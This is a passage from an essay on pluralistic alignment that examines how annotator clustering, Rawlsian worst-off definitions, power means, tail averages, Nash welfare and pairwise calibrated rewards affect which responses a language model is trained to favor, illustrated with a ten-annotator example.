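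People must then accept that some policies will go against their narrower interests. Rawls gives the example of an industry that cannot prosper without tariffs. If free trade is better from the standpoint of equal citizens or the least advantaged, it is justified even though it hurts people in that industry. A defender of coarse clusters can make the same argument about the lone annotator. Any policy will be bad for some group if developers define groups narrowly enough, so they should agree on a few broad groups and accept the result.

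#### Clusters are not social positions

This argument supports having few groups, but not groups found by statistical fit. Rawls calls his positions starting places in society. The least advantaged are people with disadvantaged family and class origins, natural endowments that let them fare less well, and worse luck in life. Sex, race and culture also define positions if basic rights depend on them. Rawls mostly leaves out positions that people enter voluntarily.

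A cluster of annotators who like short answers is not a social position in Rawls's sense. Chakraborty and colleagues attribute differences in preferences partly to race, ethnicity, age and gender, but their algorithm clusters people only by their choices. It could divide a disadvantaged group among several clusters, or put its members with people who share only their taste for brevity. The low-income students in the earlier Pell Grant example do occupy a social position, yet they might not form a cluster.

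For Rawls, choosing the relevant positions is part of the theory of justice. Developers who choose K by held-out likelihood or information criteria do so for reasons unrelated to justice. If they want to rely on Rawls, they should therefore define groups by social position before they look at anyone's preferences. K would then be the number of positions they had reason to recognize.

Rawls also thinks the number of positions is not crucial, because the difference principle gives only one of them a special role. He sees the serious difficulty as defining the least fortunate group. With clusters of annotators, choosing the number of groups and defining the least fortunate one are the same problem, since changing K changes who belongs to the worst-off cluster.

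#### What counts as badly off

Rawls measures advantage by primary goods, such as rights, opportunities, income and wealth, rather than by utility. Sen points out that people often attribute the utility version of the worst-off rule to Rawls, who never held it. Rawls assumes that people can adjust their aims to their situation, so a preference that is hard to satisfy doesn't make someone disadvantaged.

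A Rawlsian could reply that, even at K = N, the lone annotator in the worst-off cluster is not badly off in any sense that matters if their only complaint is about a chatbot's tone. This reply is stronger for matters of taste than for responses that affect people's opportunities, such as advice about financial aid. Rawls's principles are also about the basic institutions of a society, so applying them to a language model is only an analogy.

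### How large the worst-off group should be

Rawls suggests two ways to define the least advantaged. One is everybody with about the income and wealth of an unskilled worker, or less. The other is everybody with less than half the median income and wealth. He concedes that any such definition is "somewhat ad hoc".

Applying the half-median test to utility in the ten-annotator example gives a different group for each answer. Under A, the median is 10, so the group contains the pair and the lone annotator. Under B, the median is 6, so the group contains only the lone annotator. Under C, the group is empty. The test selects people by how a policy treats them, whereas clustering groups them by their preferences before there is a policy.

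Tungodden and Vallentyne (2006), in *Who are the least advantaged?*, examine whether such definitions allow any averaging within the group. Philosophers usually interpret the difference principle as leximin, but Rawls called it a "limited aggregative principle", meaning that losses to some of the least advantaged can be acceptable if others in the group gain more. Tungodden and Vallentyne prove that many common definitions don't allow this. If the cutoff is a fraction of the mean or the median, giving the group absolute priority over everybody else comes very close to taking the minimum over individuals.

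To see how the proof works in a small case, suppose the least advantaged are the people below average, and consider four distributions of utility among three people.

| Distribution | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 | Below average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 2 | 2 | 12 | Persons 1 and 2 |
| Q | 1.6 | 2 | 2 | Person 1 |
| R | 1.3 | 13 | 13 | Person 1 |
| S | 1 | 5 | 12 | Persons 1 and 2 |

One distribution must be better than another if everyone who is below average in either does at least as well in the first, and at least one of them does better. P is then better than Q, because person 1 gains and person 2 is no worse off. Q is better than R, because person 1 gains and is the only person below average in either. R is better than S, because persons 1 and 2 both gain. Adding up the utilities of the below-average group would favor S over P, by 6 to 4, but that would make the ranking circular.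 The aggregate gain in S therefore cannot justify the loss to person 1.

Tungodden and Vallentyne avoid this result by setting the cutoff a fixed number of units above the worst-off person's level. They count each person's utility only up to the cutoff, add up the results, and break ties by total utility. The ten-annotator example gives the following totals.

| Cutoff above the lowest utility | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C | Answer chosen |
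|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 units | 42 | 37 | 45 | C |
| 5 units | 56 | 55 | 45 | A |

This rule's answer depends on the width of the band, not on clusters. Tungodden and Vallentyne acknowledge another difficulty. They think the same cutoff should apply to both distributions in a comparison, but their rule can then rank distribution A above B, B above C, and C above A. They could not determine whether any rule avoids this without returning to something close to leximin.

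### Separating description from inequality aversion

K now has two jobs. It determines how finely the model describes disagreement, and it determines how averse the objective is to inequality among annotators. An obvious proposal is to leave the first job to K and give the second to a new parameter, *p*, through the size-weighted power mean:

$$M_p(\pi) = \Big( \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{n_k}{N}\, U_k(\pi)^p \Big)^{1/p}$$

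All the utilities must be positive. At *p* = 1 the power mean is the ordinary mean. As *p* approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, at −1 it is the harmonic mean, and as *p* goes to minus infinity it becomes the lowest cluster mean, as in the maxmin objective.

When every annotator has their own cluster, an extra unit of utility for a person at utility *u* is weighted in proportion to *u*^(*p*−1). At *p* = −1, a unit for somebody at 2 therefore counts 25 times as much as a unit for somebody at 10. This is one way to make Parfit's Priority View precise, since the exponent sets how much priority worse-off people get. Unlike the minimum, the power mean at any finite *p* also depends on how many people are in each cluster.

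#### How the power mean changes with K

At *p* = 1, K makes no difference if the utilities are exact, because weighting each cluster mean by its size gives back the average over all individuals:

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{n_k}{N}\, U_k(\pi) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} u_i(\pi)$$

When the exponent is below 1, splitting a cluster can lower the power mean but never raise it. A power mean with such an exponent is never higher than the ordinary mean of the same numbers, and splitting a cluster replaces its ordinary mean with a power mean of its parts. The best attainable value therefore also stays the same or falls, as it does for the minimum.

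The choice of policy can still change in either direction. With *p* = −1, the three answers in the ten-annotator example have these scores:

| Clustering | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C | Answer chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K = 1 | **7.70** | 5.70 | 4.50 | A |
| K = 2 (7, 3) | 5.04 | **5.66** | 4.50 | B |
| K = 3 (7, 2, 1) | **4.92** | 4.08 | 4.50 | A |

With two clusters, answer B scores well because the three-person cluster averages 5. With three clusters, the lone annotator's utility of 1 has its own term, and B's score falls below A's. Allowing the policy to mix answers makes the change less abrupt but doesn't remove it. The best policy gives A all the time at K = 1, about 37% of the time at K = 2 and about 59% at K = 3.

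The proposal therefore only partly separates the two roles. The exponent applies between clusters, but the objective still takes an ordinary mean within each cluster. Raising K extends the aversion to inequality to more of the differences between people, so K still affects how averse the objective is to inequality overall.

The exponent also requires a meaningful zero for utility, which comparisons don't provide. Adding 10 to everyone's utility for every answer would change the choice at K = 2 from B to A.

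#### Individual rewards built from shared parts

Full separation requires developers to apply the exponent to individuals. Each person needs their own reward estimate, though developers can still use groups or shared features to learn these. Giving every member their cluster's reward would not help, because the average over individuals would then equal the size-weighted average over clusters.

In the example, the power mean of individual utilities is highest for A at exponents above about −1.3 and for C at lower ones, whatever K is. Developers then have to defend their choice of exponent, but that is at least explicitly a choice about inequality.

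Freedman (2026), in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, separates learning from aggregation in a similar way. K is the number of shared reward functions, called bases, and each annotator's reward is their own weighted combination of all K. Freedman cites evidence that ten comparisons are enough to estimate a new person's weights. A jury of these individual rewards ranks the language model's candidate responses, and a voting rule picks the winner. A higher K can make the individual rewards more accurate, but it gives nobody an extra vote. If K is too low, the bases may not be able to express a rare preference.

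The jury and the voting rule then determine how much influence each kind of annotator has. In Freedman's experiments with simulated annotators, both could change the outcome substantially. They also matter in the ten-annotator example. If all ten people vote for their favorite, A wins with seven votes. If the jury has one member for each of the three kinds of annotator, one majority prefers A to B, another B to C, and another C to A, so no answer beats both of the others. Giving each kind one juror ignores how many annotators are of that kind, much as the maxmin objective ignores cluster size.

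### Tail averages as training objectives

The tail average, which the previous section used to compare finished policies, can also be the training objective. An equivalent definition, for a worst-off share *q*, shows how it relates to the mean and the minimum:

$$T_q(\pi) = \min_{w} \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\, u_i(\pi) \quad \text{with} \quad 0 \le w_i \le \frac{1}{qN}, \quad \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i = 1$$

The weight goes to the people with the lowest utilities, up to 1/(*qN*) each. The objective is the mean when *q* is 1, because everyone has the same weight, and the minimum when *q* is 1/*N*, because one person can have all of it. With 1,000 annotators and a 10% tail (*q* = 0.1), no annotator has more than 1% of the weight, so one person's unusual or badly estimated utility has limited influence.

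Training resembles the maxmin loop, except that each update raises the average utility of the currently worst-off share *q* of annotators instead of the reward of one cluster. The group's members can change from round to round, but its size is fixed, so everybody can see how many people the objective protects. "The policy maximizes the average for the worst-off 30%" is also much easier to debate than "the policy uses three clusters".

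Among the three answers in the example, C has the highest average for the worst-off 30% of annotators, and A has the highest for the worst-off half. Using the 30% tail is less protective than this suggests. A policy that gives A one time in nine and B otherwise raises the tail average to 4.70, compared with 4.5 for C, but the lone annotator gets only 1.2 while everybody else gets 6.4. The tail average can hide a badly-off member, just as a cluster average can. With a 20% tail, C is best even if the policy can mix answers.

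Tungodden and Vallentyne object to defining the least advantaged as a percentage of the population. They consider the definition useful in practice but theoretically unsound, because the boundary can separate people who are equally well off. If five people have utilities of 1, 1, 2, 3 and 4, the bottom 20% contains only one of the two people at 1. The objection is weaker against a tail average, because its value is the same whichever of those two people it includes. In training, developers can divide the weight equally among people who are tied.

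The more serious requirement is to have each person's utility on a common scale. If developers have only cluster rewards, they must assume that everyone in a cluster gets the same utility, and the result again depends on K. With the two-cluster split, the 30% tail would be the three-person cluster, and the objective would select B instead of C.

The share also remains arbitrary. No data can show that 30% is right and 20% is wrong, and Rawls's remark about ad hoc definitions applies here too. A developer can give reasons for a share, such as how much influence one person should have, but different reasons will support different shares.

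### Methods without annotator clusters

#### Nash welfare over individual users

Ahmed and Ghasemi (2026), in *Multi-User Dueling Bandits*, use each user's preferences separately. Their learner repeatedly shows all users two options and records which each user prefers. The paper assumes every user has a favorite option, which they are more likely than not to choose over any other. An option's score for a user is twice its probability of beating that favorite, so the favorite scores 1 and an option that never beats it scores 0.

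The learner chooses a policy to maximize Nash welfare, here the product of all users' expected scores, so the policy cannot ignore any user completely. Maximizing this product gives the same result as maximizing the power mean with *p* = 0 and a separate cluster for each user.

If the utilities in the ten-annotator example are Bradley–Terry rewards, the best mixture gives A about 80% of the time and B about 20%. Compared with always giving A, this lowers the lone annotator's expected utility from 3 to 2.6 and raises the pair's from 2 to 3. This approach doesn't require choosing K, but the product fixes a moderate aversion to inequality, and the scores give each user's favorite the same value however much that user stands to gain or lose.

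Individual fairness also has a learning cost. Ahmed and Ghasemi measure how far the policies used during learning fall short of the best one. Over *T* rounds with *m* options and *D* users, they prove that in the hardest cases the expected total shortfall grows at least in proportion to

$$T^{2/3} \min(m, D)^{1/3}$$

whereas standard methods for a single set of preferences can keep it to the order of log *T*. To estimate a user's scores, the learner has to show that user's favorite, which may be worthless to everybody else. Multiplying both the options and the users by eight doubles this lower bound.

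#### Pairwise calibrated rewards

Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, use neither clusters nor annotator identities. They learn several reward functions, each with a weight, and train a separate policy on each. The set is pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of responses, the total weight of the reward functions that score the first one higher equals the share of annotators who prefer it. For example, if 70% of annotators prefer one response to another, the reward functions that score it higher should have 70% of the total weight.

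One advantage of this approach is that developers don't have to assume that people fall into stable groups, and a person can agree with different people on different subjects. Another is that the number of reward functions doesn't have to grow with the population. If developers could use the true reward functions of 25 randomly chosen annotators, the expected squared error would be at most 0.01, or about 10 percentage points of error per pair, whether the population was a thousand or a billion. Halpern and colleagues prove more generally that the number of reward functions needed is at most proportional to 1 divided by the permitted squared error.

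The method was tested by fitting up to eight reward models on each of four datasets. Two to four models often matched the share of annotators who preferred each response more closely than any single reward that always picks a winner, and the gains tapered off at about six. That baseline is easy to beat where people disagree, because such a reward can only predict shares of 0% or 100%. A standard Bradley–Terry model predicts probabilities, so it could match the shares for many pairs without representing different points of view. The reward models also ranked new responses differently from one another, which is better evidence of pluralism.

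Developers still have to choose the number of reward functions. Halpern and colleagues suggest fixing it in advance or stopping when the error on validation data stops falling. They also prefer a small number for ethical reasons, because they worry that extreme personalization could reinforce biases and create echo chambers.

What users receive also depends on how a calibrated set of policies is deployed. Halpern and colleagues describe several options: show responses from all the policies, combine those responses into one answer, pick the policy that suits the user, or choose a policy at random according to its weight. In the ten-annotator example, a perfectly calibrated set has one reward function for each kind of annotator, with weights of 70%, 20% and 10%. Choosing at random would give the lone annotator an expected utility of 2.75, and the mean across all ten would be 6.98. Letting people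 choose would give everyone their favorite answer. Random choice gives each group influence in proportion to its size, rather than giving priority to whoever is worst off.

Another part of the method directly disadvantages unusual annotators. Halpern and colleagues prove that developers can remove reward functions that disagree too much with the population without losing too much calibration, and they see this as a way to exclude extreme or undesirable views. The lone annotator's reward function disagrees with a random annotator on 60% of comparisons, the pair's on 53% and the majority's on 20%. If developers removed every reward function with more than 2.5 times the lowest possible disagreement, only the majority's would remain.

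Shares of preferences also contain too little information to identify the worst-off person. Suppose half of a population ranks three responses X, Y, Z and the other half ranks them Z, Y, X. Every pair splits 50–50, and Y is everybody's second choice. If the two halves instead rank them X, Z, Y and Y, Z, X, every pair still splits 50–50, but Z is everybody's second choice. If people strongly dislike their last choice, a maxmin policy should favor Y in the first population and Z in the second. A set of reward functions can therefore be perfectly calibrated to both populations and still lead developers to the wrong compromise. To tell the populations apart, developers would need to know which choices came from the same person, or ask people to rank all three responses.
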